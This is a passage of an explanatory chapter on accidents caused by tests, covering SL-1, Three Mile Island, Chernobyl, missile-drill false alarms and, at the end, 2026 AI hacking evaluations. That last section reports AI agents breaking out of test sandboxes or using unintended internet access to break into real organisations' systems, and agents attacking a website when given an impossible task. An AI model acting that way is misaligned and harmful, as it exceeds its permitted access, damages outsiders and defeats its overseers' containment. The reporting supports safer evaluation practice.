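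The burst released about 130 megawatt-seconds, as much energy as the reactor normally produced in 43 seconds. This figure, from General Electric in July 1962, is the best because it comes from the wires, which were meant for the planned measurement but recorded the accident. Other published figures are earlier and rougher. The board gave estimates from 50 to 500 megawatt-seconds in 1961, and Tardiff gave about 300 in April 1962.

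Less than 1 per cent of the energy went into moving things, but this was enough to wreck the reactor. Steam drove a seven-foot column of water into the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact produced pressures of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, shot heavy plugs out of the lid and threw the vessel about nine feet into the air. General Electric thought the most destructive effects would not have occurred in an open vessel.

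The water had room to accelerate because the evening crew, following orders, had already pumped it down to two and a half feet below the lid. The training manual required a full vessel before anyone removed a drive, so a crew reversing the steps exactly would have lowered the water last. Nobody then knew that the order mattered. A full vessel would have left the water much less room to accelerate, though it would not have prevented the burst of power.

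The alarm reached the fire stations at 9:01 p.m. Two of the men died instantly, and the third died of a head wound about two hours later. Radiation near the reactor was about 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a rescuer a potentially fatal dose in half an hour. The board reported that 22 people received between 3 and 27 roentgens during the rescue and the first week of recovery.

### Why one rod was enough

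The designers had laid out the core for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods. The plant had to be small and light for use at remote sites, and early experiments showed that 40 assemblies and five rods were enough. Tardiff explained that this reduction gave the central rod an abnormally large share of the control. Raising it could make the reactor critical even with the other four rods fully inserted, and this had been true since the reactor first ran.

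The reactor then lost some of its boron, which absorbs neutrons. New fuel has more reactivity than it needs, so the designers had welded boron strips to the fuel assemblies to offset the excess. The boron was supposed to burn away at about the same pace as the fuel. In August 1960 inspectors found strips bent, corroded and partly missing. Reactivity was about 2 per cent higher than predicted. The boron had originally offset about 11 per cent, so engineers estimated that about 18 per cent of it was gone. Combustion Engineering later warned that such estimates were unreliable. Handling the fuel dislodged more boron, so the operators stopped the inspections and kept the reactor running. The board thought a prudent operator would have stopped the reactor for a thorough review.

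As reactivity increased, the central rod did not have to be lifted as far to make the reactor critical. It had to reach 19.2 inches early in the core's life, 16.1 inches by February 1960, and 14.3 inches by September. In November the operators added strips of cadmium, another absorber, but they did not measure the rod's critical position again.

The reactor might not have exploded if none of its boron had been missing. Combustion Engineering estimated that the reactor would become prompt critical with the rod 2.2 inches above the critical position. If the same gap applied to the new core, the rod would have had to reach about 21.4 inches, so lifting it to 20 inches would not have been enough. However, the explosion itself probably trapped the rod at 20 inches, and in a core with more boron the rod might have kept rising.

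The crew's written instructions were of little help. The manual limited lifting the rod to four inches during dismantling but gave no reason. Its instructions for reassembling the drive were just the "reverse of disassembly" and a reminder to take particular care with cooling pipes that might leak. The instructions included a caution about a metal cover that was heavy and awkward to remove, but none about lifting the rod.

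Tardiff wrote that the operators' training covered the danger well and that the board had found them aware of it. But an operator could know that a lift was dangerous without knowing how far he could safely go. By Tardiff's account, the crew should have had at least 12 inches to spare. Nothing on the reactor enforced the limit, so the operator had to judge the height himself.

### Why the rod rose

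Before anyone opened the vessel, the board thought a stuck rod was the least implausible explanation. A rod that jammed while the men were pulling hard could have come free suddenly and shot upwards. The rods had a history of sticking. Tardiff counted 84 faults in about 4,300 movements, 33 of them in the last two months. When the operators shut the reactor down on 23 December, three of the five rods failed to drop properly. The bent boron strips might have squeezed the channels in which the rods moved.

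The central rod, however, had the best record of the five. Combustion Engineering found that it had dropped into the core 130 times in the previous six months, with one brief hesitation. On 23 December it fell cleanly in 0.81 seconds. It was completely surrounded by assemblies with two boron strips each, so if the strips were causing the trouble, it should have been the worst affected. If the crew had reached the last step, they had already lifted this rod once that evening. It could still have jammed, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

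The accident could also have happened without a jam. Volunteers could lift a copy of the rod as fast as the burst required, and General Electric concluded that the real lift had taken less than maximum effort. The man lifting the rod may have misjudged how high he was raising it. Another suggestion is that he was working it up and down to make it move more freely. In December the operators had received orders to exercise the rods regularly, though with the motors, not by hand. A third suggestion is that he lifted it too far on purpose, but the board found no evidence of sabotage, and General Electric offered no motive for the lift.

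Investigators concluded that an explosion had not raised the rod. Specialists from the Stanford Research Institute found no sign of chemical explosives. Hydrogen exploding under the lid would have lifted the other rods too, but they were still in the core.

The reason for the lift is unknown, which weakens the case for precautions that depend on it. A warning in the manual might have stopped a man who did not understand the danger, but it would not have helped if the rod suddenly came free. The board also suggested that instruments with an audible signal might have alerted the crew, since most of the recorders were off that night and nobody was in the control room. A signal could have helped if someone was raising the rod slowly. But at the two feet per second that the board thought necessary for such a burst, the reactor would have gone from critical to prompt critical in about a tenth of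 a second, too quickly for the crew to react.

A mechanical stop would have protected against a mistake, a jam or an attempt to free the rod, though a saboteur could have removed it. Combustion Engineering was already developing a better solution, a drive that a crew could connect without raising the rod. It had built the first one by May 1961 and was about to test it.

### Whether the measurement caused the accident

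No test was running at SL-1. The men were at the reactor that night because of the wires, but an ordinary repair would have exposed them to the same danger, so SL-1 is a borderline case of an accident caused by testing.

How the organisation divided its work is a better reason to include the case. The site's safety committee reviewed proposed tests but did not routinely review the reactor's operation. Combustion Engineering provided supervisors on any shift with non-routine work. It had suggested assigning them regularly because development work was increasing, but the Atomic Energy Commission decided against this. The Commission's staff thought night supervisors would partly defeat the purpose of learning how a military crew managed alone. As a result, engineers supervised the insertion of the wires, but nobody from the company supervised the more dangerous job of reassembling the reactor.

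A count of the deaths caused by tests should therefore list SL-1 separately. The safety review for a measurement should cover the whole job, from removing the first part to replacing the last.

### The one-rod rule

Reactor designers now follow a rule that people often trace to SL-1. A reactor must stay shut down with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn and all the others inserted. Let M be the amount by which reactivity is below zero with every rod in, and let w be the reactivity that the most effective rod adds when it is fully out. The rule requires

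M > w.

SL-1 was far from meeting it. Combustion Engineering estimated M at about 2.9 per cent at the time of the accident. Raising the central rod to 20 inches brought the reactivity to about +2.4 per cent, so even this partial withdrawal added roughly 5.3 per cent. The designers could have used more rods, each with a smaller share of the control, but this would have made the plant more complicated. They could also have used less fuel, but this would have shortened the core's life.

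The rule protects people whatever their reason for lifting a rod, and no one on the night shift has to remember it. It does not protect a crew who raise two rods. It also requires an accurate value of M. At SL-1, M had fallen from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent before the operators added the cadmium. M can change, so operators need to recheck it whenever the fuel or the absorbers change in a way that nobody predicted.

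### Valves left closed at Three Mile Island

Forgetting to restore a system after a test can also be dangerous, and the danger may not appear until days later. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators needed water to carry away the reactor's heat, so three emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve in each of the two lines blocked their water. About eight minutes into the accident, an operator noticed the closed valves and opened them. Lights on the control panel had shown that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

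Workers had closed both valves two days earlier to test the emergency system and should have reopened them afterwards. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, could not establish whether the workers had failed to reopen the valves or someone had closed them again later. The simpler explanation is that the workers did not reopen them.

Much of the core melted because a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water that would have kept the core covered. They did not realise for more than two hours that the relief valve was open. The Kemeny commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, though they added to the operators' confusion. The core would probably have melted even if the emergency feedwater valves had been open,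 so the test did not cause the accident. But the closed valves may have left the plant without emergency feedwater for up to two days, and a plant needs that supply when it loses its normal feedwater.

Having two lines should have protected the plant from one forgotten valve. Suppose workers leave a valve closed after one test in 100. If the mistakes were independent, they would leave both valves closed after only one test in 10,000. But when the same people close both valves for the same test, whatever makes them forget one is likely to make them forget the other, so the chance of leaving both closed may be close to one in 100. It is safer to test one line and restore it fully before touching the other.

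### A procedure for preparation and restoration

Before the work starts, the planner should list every change that people will make for the test, including those needed only to gain access. The list should also record what each change takes away, because ordinary parts can provide protection that nobody thinks of as a safety device. The motor at SL-1 raised the central rod at 1.85 inches a minute. Once the crew had removed the drive, a man could raise the rod hundreds of times faster. A list for SL-1 might have included these entries:

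| Change | What it takes away | How to confirm restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Move the shielding blocks | Protection from radiation | Measure the radiation outside the blocks |
| Remove the rod drives | The limit on how fast a rod can rise | Raise each rod by motor and time its fall |
| Insert the wires | Some of the space in the cooling channels | After the measurement, count the wires as they come out |
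| Turn off the recorders | Warning of a growing chain reaction | Check the readings before anyone lifts a rod |

For each stage of the work, the planner should then ask what could happen if a person made one movement as far and as fast as their strength allowed, even if that exceeded the safe limit in the instructions. At SL-1, lifting the central rod too far caused an explosion. Lifting another rod as far might not have, but the manual gave the same lifting step for all of them.

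If a single movement could be catastrophic, people should make that movement impossible before they start the job. At SL-1, a collar on the rack could have done this by catching against the rack's housing after four inches. It would have had to withstand a sudden jerk, in case a jammed rod came free. It would also have been another temporary part to remove, so it would have belonged on the list. But if someone forgot to remove it, the operators would have discovered the mistake safely, because the rod would not have risen past four inches when they tried to start the reactor. Wherever possible, temporary protection should be designed so that forgetting to remove it is safe.

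When the work is finished, someone who did not take part in it should check every entry on the list by looking at the valve or rod itself, rather than rely on a colleague's signature or memory. Two people doing a job together can easily share the same mistake, and having two men on the lid at SL-1 did not prevent the accident.

The benefit of an independent check can be large. In the earlier example of standby equipment, failures and testing together made the equipment unavailable 0.63 per cent of the time. If one test in 100 also left a valve closed until the next test, the equipment would be unavailable for about another 1 per cent of the time. A checker who caught nine of every ten such mistakes would reduce that addition to 0.1 per cent, but one who signed on trust without checking would not reduce it at all.

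Operators should also run the restored equipment as it will run in service, because this can reveal a mistake that two people have overlooked. If a full run would damage the plant, they can lock each valve in its correct position and have every new shift check it. They should remove any tags left from the work, in case one is covering a warning light.

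## Keeping to the plan while the test runs: Chernobyl

Careful preparation does little good if the crew then runs the test under different conditions. At Chernobyl, the reactor's power fell sharply before the test, and the crew went ahead at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 without asking anyone to review the change.

### What the rundown test was for

The slowing turbine was part of Unit 4's protection in case a large coolant pipe broke at the same moment that outside electricity was lost. The reactor had three fast sources of emergency water. Two used compressed gas, and the third used electric pumps that the turbine was supposed to power as it slowed, until the diesel generators started. Engineers call this slowing of the turbine the rundown.

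A generator's voltage depends on its speed and on the strength of its magnetic field. As the generator slows, a regulator can maintain the voltage for a while by strengthening the field. The regulator could not do this for long enough in 1982, so engineers modified the equipment and tried again in 1984 and 1985. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the 1986 programme, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the earlier results had been unsatisfactory and the equipment still needed finishing touches. The slowing generator had to power one main coolant pump on each side of the reactor in 1982 and 1984, and two on each side in 1985 and 1986.

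The Soviet state commission, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, thought the planners were wrong to treat the test as purely electrical, because it changed the power supply of essential equipment and interfered with the reactor's protection. In its 1991 report, which the IAEA reprinted, the commission argued that the reactor's designers, its scientific managers and the regulator should approve such tests. This implies they had not approved this one.

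It is less clear whether the station broke a rule by leaving them out. The commission found that national regulations did not require their approval. A second group of Soviet experts, whose report appears in the same IAEA volume, cited a station procedure that required the regulator to clear any change affecting nuclear safety. Both can be right if the station believed the test did not affect nuclear safety. In that case, the test's classification decided who would see the programme, as it had for the Apollo 1 rehearsal.

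The commission did not object to the basic idea of the test. It criticised the programme's safety measures, but thought that the programme and the station's other instructions were together enough to run the test safely under the planned conditions.

### From half power to the explosion

The operators judged how much control they had left by the **reactivity margin**, the reactivity the core would gain if they pulled out every control rod. The margin is counted in standard rods, so at a margin of 15, the rods in the core hold back as much reactivity as 15 fully inserted standard rods. The operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run at a margin below 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

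The table uses records the IAEA published, except for the midnight figures, which come from Dyatlov. Power means heat output, which was 3,200 megawatts (MW) at full power.

| Time | Event | Power (MW) | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power | About 3,200 | 31 |
| 07:10 | Reactor runs at about half power | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Crew isolate the emergency core cooling system; the Kiev grid controller asks for a delay | About half power | 16.8 at 15:20 |
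| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction | About half power | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:00 | Night shift takes over | 760 | 24 |
| 00:28 | Power collapses | From 500 to 30 | Unknown |
| 01:03 | Power steadies | 200 | Unknown |
| 01:22:30 | Computer stores the reactor's readings | 200 | 8, calculated later |
| 01:23:04 | Turbine's steam valves close and the rundown begins | 200 | |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the shutdown button | 200 | |
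| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal high and fast-rising power | Over 530 | |
| 01:23:49 | Instruments signal a burst fuel channel | | |

The margin fell, recovered and fell again mainly because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well. Most of it comes from iodine-135, a product of fission that decays into xenon with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. The xenon disappears by decaying, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, and by absorbing neutrons. If I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and P is the power, the amount of xenon changes at a rate of roughly

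λ_I·I − λ_X·X − b·P·X,

where λ_I and λ_X are the decay rates and b measures how readily xenon absorbs neutrons. When operators cut the power, the last term shrinks immediately, but the iodine from the previous hours keeps producing xenon. The xenon therefore builds up for several hours, and the operators must withdraw rods to keep the reactor running. Later the iodine runs down and the margin recovers.

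The grid controller's delay probably did not cause the xenon buildup, although people often blame it. The reactivity margin was already close to the limit when the controller requested the delay at 14:00, and it rose by about nine rods between 15:20 and 23:10. The delay did harm the test by moving the work to the night shift, which took over the reactor in the middle of the final power reduction.

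At 00:28 the operators were changing from one automatic control system to another when power fell to about 30 MW. The IAEA's safety advisers at first blamed operator error, but in 1992 they accepted that the operators might not have made an error. The Shteynberg commission thought that one controller had switched off for an unknown reason, and that its replacements could not take over because their measuring circuits were out of balance.

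At 30 MW the reactor was destroying very little xenon, while the iodine left from running at half power kept producing more. To raise the power again, the operators had to pull out more control rods. They had the reactor steady at 200 MW by 01:03 and went no higher. The IAEA advisers said the crew were unable to reach the planned 700 MW, whereas Dyatlov said they stayed at 200 MW because it was enough for the test. By either account, the crew replaced the planned test power with a lower one within about half an hour.

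The staff also kept the turbine's generator disconnected from the grid from 00:41 to 01:16 to measure its vibrations, which was not part of the rundown programme. Xenon was probably still accumulating during these 35 minutes.

### Why the shutdown button raised the power

SL-1 needed water to slow its neutrons, but Chernobyl used graphite blocks. The water in Chernobyl's core mostly absorbed neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so more steam meant more reactivity. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say such a reactor has a **positive void coefficient**.

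Hot uranium has the opposite effect, because it captures more neutrons without splitting. Near full power, this was enough to make the reactor stable. At low power, however, the same increase in heat produced a much larger volume of steam, whose effect outweighed that of the hot uranium. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1 after the advisory group that wrote it, says the reactor became unstable below about 20 per cent of full power, or 640 MW. The test was planned for slightly more power than that but took place at far less.

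The crew had no measurement showing that reactivity would rise with power at 200 MW. By Dyatlov's account, the station's latest measurement, made near full power, showed that reactivity fell by 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ β for each extra megawatt, where β is the reactivity that takes a critical reactor to prompt critical. At that rate, an increase of 100 MW would have lowered reactivity by 0.017 β. Before the accident, nobody had measured or calculated how much reactivity would rise with power at 200 MW.

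Lower power also left the operators with fewer instruments. Below about 320 MW, the control system relied entirely on detectors outside the core. These were all level with the middle of the core, so they could not show whether the top or the bottom was producing more power. This mattered because the core was 7 metres high and its upper and lower halves were behaving almost as separate reactors, with a band of xenon between them.

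The control rods made the situation far worse. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the operators withdrew a rod, the graphite filled the middle of the rod's channel and kept out water that would have absorbed neutrons. This left 1.25 metres of water at each end of the core. When the rod came down again, absorber entered the top of the core, but graphite replaced water at the bottom. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, reactivity at the bottom rose.

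The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the water below it. A rod that was already partly inserted had completed this stage and could reduce reactivity straight away. That is why the margin mattered so much. Research after the accident, which the Shteynberg commission cited, estimated the effect of an emergency shutdown at three different margins:

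| Margin | Effect of inserting the rods |
|---|---|
| 30 rods | Reactivity falls strongly |
| 15 rods | Reactivity falls by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reactivity is higher than before for the first eight seconds |

When the operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, the margin was about 8. The alarms for high and fast-rising power came three seconds later. In one calculation, the reactor's total power after 6.5 seconds was 31 or 64 times its starting value, depending on differences of up to 20 per cent in the initial power distribution. That is 6,200 or 12,800 MW, about two or four times full power, with most of it in the lower part of the core. Fuel there disintegrated and burst its channels. The escaping steam lifted the reactor's cover, jamming the rods about halfway down.

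Thirty-one station staff and emergency workers died, according to the IAEA's 1986 report, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people from the surrounding 30 kilometres.

### The warning from Ignalina

Specialists measured the rod defect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, warned that an emergency shutdown after a reduction to half power might add reactivity. It expected a more thorough analysis to reveal other dangerous situations.

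The specialists proposed redesigning the rods, studying how the reactor would behave in an emergency given the rods' real characteristics, and meanwhile limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely. In February 1984 the chief design institute told stations that it intended to let operators fully withdraw at most 150 of the 211 rods and to require the others to stay at least half a metre into the core. But nobody added the limit to the operating instructions, and the rods' design stayed the same. The IAEA advisers reported a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

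The commission calculated that the limit could still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, so it would not have been a complete remedy. But the operators would have learned from it that rod positions affected the emergency shutdown. They knew the margin only as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core.

The missing review of the test programme was therefore a lost opportunity, because the organisations that should have seen the programme included the two that knew about the defect. They had already failed to act on their own warning, so their approval would not have guaranteed that the test was safe. But a specific question about how the reactor would shut down at the end of this test would have been harder to put off than a general defect.

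### Which protection bypasses mattered

A **protection bypass** switches off an automatic safety function so that a test can proceed. At Unit 4, the operators could do this by connecting a wire between two terminals, and the procedures allowed it in some circumstances. The 1986 accounts gave great weight to the crew's bypasses, but INSAG-7, the IAEA advisers' revised report of 1992, concluded that the bypasses had not caused the accident.

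| Protection | What the crew did | Likely effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Isolated it about 11 hours beforehand | None |
| Shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Without the block, the reactor might have exploded 36 seconds sooner |
| Shutdown when water in the steam drums is low | Left it at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | Probably none |
| Turbine stop when steam pressure is low | Lowered the setting from 55 to 50 kg/cm² | None |

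The new knowledge about the rods changed the assessment of the two-turbine shutdown. One turbine had been off since the previous afternoon, so closing the valves of the other would normally have triggered an immediate automatic shutdown of the reactor. In 1986 the advisers believed that this would have saved the reactor, but it would have inserted the same faulty rods into a core in much the same state. The procedures also required the operators to block this automatic shutdown at low power.

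The water-level setting is harder to dismiss. The water passed the −600 mm mark at 00:34, so the correct setting would have shut the reactor down before the crew had brought it back to 200 MW. INSAG-7 says that this protection would not have affected the accident. The Shteynberg commission suspected that any emergency shutdown from 00:30 onward would have damaged the core, but said this needed further study to confirm. A shutdown at 00:34 might have destroyed the reactor too, or it might have ended the test safely.

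The crew damaged their protection most by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, which left the emergency shutdown unable to do its job without triggering an alarm. They did this without switching anything off, so a planner who lists only the disabled functions would miss it. The list should also include what each remaining function needs in order to work. The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl needed enough rods already partly inserted.

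The harmless bypasses were still poor practice. The IAEA advisers took the long hours without emergency cooling as a sign of a lax attitude to such protection, both in the procedures and among the operators. After the accident, reactors of this type received a system that required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

### The dispute over blame

Within days of the accident, Soviet specialists disagreed about its cause. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who headed a group at the Kurchatov Institute studying the safety of these reactors, told the institute's director that the core's design had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. But in June a senior scientific council met twice and reduced the causes to errors by the staff.

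Soviet experts took that version to the IAEA's meeting in Vienna in August. They attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the crew. They described the positive void coefficient but did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible, and in INSAG-1 they wrote that the operators had deliberately broken rules by withdrawing most of the rods and switching off safety systems. They also criticised the written test procedures and warned that some details would probably prove wrong.

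One such detail was a supposed ban on running the reactor below 700 MW. Soviet experts had told the advisers about it in conversation, but no such rule existed at the time. Running all eight main coolant pumps was not forbidden either.

The Shteynberg commission went through the crew's actions one by one. It found four violations of the operating rules:

- They ran the reactor with a margin of 15 rods or less.
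- They disconnected the emergency core cooling.
- They left the water-level protection at the wrong setting.
- They let some pumps exceed their permitted flow.

Only the low margin contributed much to the disaster, and the crew had little chance of tracking it. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the account. It also became unreliable during the test. The commission concluded that the design made the consequences so severe. It cited psychological studies that found the staff comparable to those at other stations.

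In INSAG-7, the IAEA's advisers moved a long way towards this view, giving more weight to the reactor's design, the missing safety analysis and the weak regulator. They still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor. They most harshly criticised the crew for changing the test on the spot when the crew knew that the reactor was not in the condition the plan required.

Dyatlov rejected even that, writing in Nuclear Engineering International that the design was the "sole reason" for the accident. The Soviet authorities had imprisoned him from December 1986 until 1990, when they released him on health grounds, so he had strong reasons to defend the crew. He conceded that the crew had overlooked the fall in the margin, but argued that operators will always make mistakes and that this one should have caused an unplanned shutdown at worst.

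He was right about the shutdown button. It is meant for use when something has already gone wrong, so a crew's mistakes don't excuse a design in which pressing it can make the reactor explode. His claim that the defect was the only cause is much weaker. Reactors with the same rods had shut down many times without exploding, so the defect led to an explosion here only because the crew had put the reactor in an unusual state.

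He also argued that no rule forbade the crew to run at 200 MW, and the commission agreed. The rules were less clear about whether they could raise the power again after it had collapsed. To do so after a short shutdown from less than half power, they needed to have had a margin of at least 30 rods before the shutdown, and at midnight they had 24. But the procedures defined a shutdown as a fall to "zero" without saying how to measure it. The neutron instruments read zero for about five minutes, while the estimated heat output never fell below about 30 MW. The crew therefore broke the rule if zero referred to the neutron reading, but if it referred to heat output, they had only reduced power.

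A crew who wanted to finish the test could easily choose the second reading. The commission thought a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what had influenced them. General operating rules cannot cover every improvised test, so the test programme needed to include conditions for stopping.

### Whether the test caused the accident

The rundown that the engineers wanted to measure seems to have done little harm. Over its 36 seconds, the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15 per cent. This produced more steam and some extra reactivity, but the commission found that the automatic rods could easily compensate. The records show no increase in power before the operator pressed the button. The commission therefore concluded that pressing the button started the accident.

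The IAEA advisers were less certain. They thought the falling flow had probably added some reactivity, and the rods had then probably been decisive. These views are compatible, because a small effect from the falling flow could have left the core closer to a runaway power rise without changing its measured power, which the automatic controller was holding steady.

Nobody knows for certain why the operator pressed the button. According to Dyatlov, the crew had agreed to shut the reactor down when the rundown began, the control room was quiet, and the order came late for no obvious reason. If he is right, they were completing the plan rather than reacting to an emergency.

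The reactor was due for a maintenance shutdown anyway, and in the ordinary procedure the crew could also press the same button after reducing power to 160 MW. But without the test, they would have had little reason to pull out more rods at 00:28 and hold the reactor at low power for another 55 minutes. They could have kept reducing power, starting with a margin of about 24. The rods would then probably have been in a better position to stop the reaction.

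The test therefore caused the accident, but the fatal step was trying to restore the test conditions. The same danger could have arisen in normal operation. The commission described how an automatic reduction from full power could have cut a permitted margin of 26 rods to below 15 within about an hour. Any shutdown after that might have had the same result.

Running the rundown test before the reactor entered service would probably have been safer, even with the faulty rods, though this is an inference because nobody tried it. The new core had about 240 additional absorbers, which made its void coefficient negative. By April 1986 only one was left, and three quarters of the fuel assemblies were from the first load and well used. A new reactor that had run only briefly would also have contained less xenon, and an accident would have released fewer long-lived radioactive products. The specialists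 starting up the reactor were measuring the rod defect, and they could have begun the rundown tests at low power and reviewed each result before raising the power.

### A stop rule for the rundown test

The IAEA advisers complained that the crew "did not stop and think" when they could not restore the planned power. With a stop rule, planners decide in advance what will halt a test, when nobody is yet under pressure to finish it. For a test like this one, the rule can be short: if the crew cannot reach or hold the planned conditions, they halt the test, and nobody resumes it in a changed form until the people who approved the original have reviewed the change.

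The usual objection is that stopping wastes a rare opportunity. The Chernobyl station had attempted the rundown about once a year, so a cancelled test might have meant a long wait. Let C be the cost of postponing a test, L the loss in a disaster and q the chance that the unreviewed change leads to one. Continuing is worthwhile only if

q < C/L.

If a disaster would do 100,000 times as much harm as a postponement, the risk of disaster, q, must be below one in 100,000 to justify going ahead. The crew at Chernobyl had no analysis of the reactor at 200 MW, so they could not have shown that the risk was anywhere near that small.

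Planners can make it easier to stop a test by getting an alternative approved in advance. If 200 MW was enough to spin the turbine, the Chernobyl planners could have asked the designers beforehand whether the reactor was safe at that power, and either answer would have been useful.

A limit works only if someone can measure it in time. At Chernobyl, the margin fell by 16 rods between midnight and the test. If all of this happened in the 35 minutes when the crew were raising the power again, the margin was falling by 0.46 rods a minute. A reading 15 minutes old would then have been about 7 rods too high. To avoid going below a limit m when the quantity falls at a rate r and each reading is τ minutes old, the crew must stop at

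m + rτ.

With a limit of 15 rods, that means stopping at 22. If no reading is available, the crew should act as though they had passed the limit.

Stopping the test also has to be safe. If the commission's suspicion was right, abandoning the test at 00:35 by pressing the shutdown button might still have destroyed the reactor. The programme therefore needed a way to stop that the designers had checked for the state the reactor would be in. Lowering the partly inserted rods first, a few at a time, might have been safer than dropping all of them together, but only the designers could have confirmed this.

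The following stop rule uses limits the planners could have set in April 1986 without knowing about the fault in the rods. The temperature and time limits are illustrative, and the designers would have had to confirm them.

| Stop the test if | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|
| Power falls below 700 MW before the rundown begins, even briefly | Nobody has reviewed the test at a lower power |
| The margin is below 26 rods, or the latest reading is more than 15 minutes old | Below 26, the reactor already needs special permission to run |
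| Water enters the core less than 10 °C below its boiling point | The normal difference is about 14 °C, and a smaller one lets steam form suddenly |
| The rundown has not begun within 30 minutes of reaching test power | Xenon is changing the state of the core |
| Anyone proposes a step that is not in the programme | The reviewers have not considered it |

One engineer with no other task watches the limits and can stop the test without asking the person in charge of it. Once the test is stopped, the crew follow the approved shutdown method, and nobody withdraws control rods to try to save the test. The test does not resume until it has been reviewed again.

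By Dyatlov's figures, the margin limit alone would have stopped the test at midnight, when the margin stood at 24 rods. If the chief engineer had given permission to continue, the power limit would have stopped it by 00:28, before the crew began withdrawing rods to raise the power again. Under today's stricter limits, operators may not run this type of reactor steadily below 700 MW, and they must shut it down if the margin falls below 30 rods. The margin was already down to 26 rods when the crew resumed the power reduction at 23:10, so under the 30-rod limit they could not have begun the test that night.

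## Keeping a test apart from the real world: drills and AI evaluations

A stop rule works only if the people running a test know what the test is doing. A missile drill or a test of an AI system's hacking skill can harm people far away who have never heard of it. Those people depend on the **test boundary**, which is whatever stops actions and signals from passing between the test and the real world. A boundary can fail because people mistake the test's signals for real ones, or because the test's actions reach real targets.

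### Drills that people took for real

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the computers that handled real warnings. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, found no missiles, and called off the alert within about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. After the false alarm, NORAD built a separate facility for testing software so that engineers no longer had to use the live system.

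On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded missile warning over the telephone. According to the Federal Communications Commission's report, the recording included the word "exercise" several times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". An officer who had just come on duty heard only that sentence, believed it, and sent a real alert to phones across the state. The software used the same screens for tests and live alerts, and one person could send either. The agency knew within minutes that no missile was coming, but it had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to phones.

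In Hawaii, an officer mistook a drill for an attack, and the alert he sent reached the public. NORAD recovered faster because its officers could check sensors that the test data had not affected, and because they had not yet told the public anything. Drill planners can use equipment that cannot send live alerts, leave out wording reserved for real emergencies, and write the cancellation message in advance.

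### Testing AI systems for hacking skill

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can break into computers to decide what safeguards it needs. In a common format called capture-the-flag, testers hide a piece of text on a practice network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to confine its actions.

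Testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because the filters would hide some of what the model can do. This protection bypass may leave the test environment's boundary as the only thing keeping the agent out of other people's computers.

Several of these boundaries failed in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins during tests that it ran with an outside firm, Irregular. The third report is *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests in all three reports measured hacking ability. In a fourth case, agents attacked the website of Epoch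 AI, a non-profit research group, while the company Trajectory Labs was testing whether the agents would respect limits when faced with an impossible task.

| Test | Safeguards switched off | Boundary | Harm to outsiders | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Filters, automatic review of actions, monitoring of reasoning | Sandbox without internet access | Intrusion into Hugging Face's servers; some private data taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
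| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | Filters and the usual monitoring | Supposed lack of internet access | Three organisations breached; harmful code ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, reviewing old records |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Filters | None on the internet beyond the task itself | None found | AISI's security team |
| Trajectory Labs, October | None | None at first, then a copy of the website and network blocks | Attempted break-ins | Epoch AI |

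Some of the agents were connected to the internet by mistake, some were connected by design, and some broke out of containment. These cases need different remedies, because stronger containment does not address a connection that someone provided on purpose.

### Internet access by mistake

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions in every case said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

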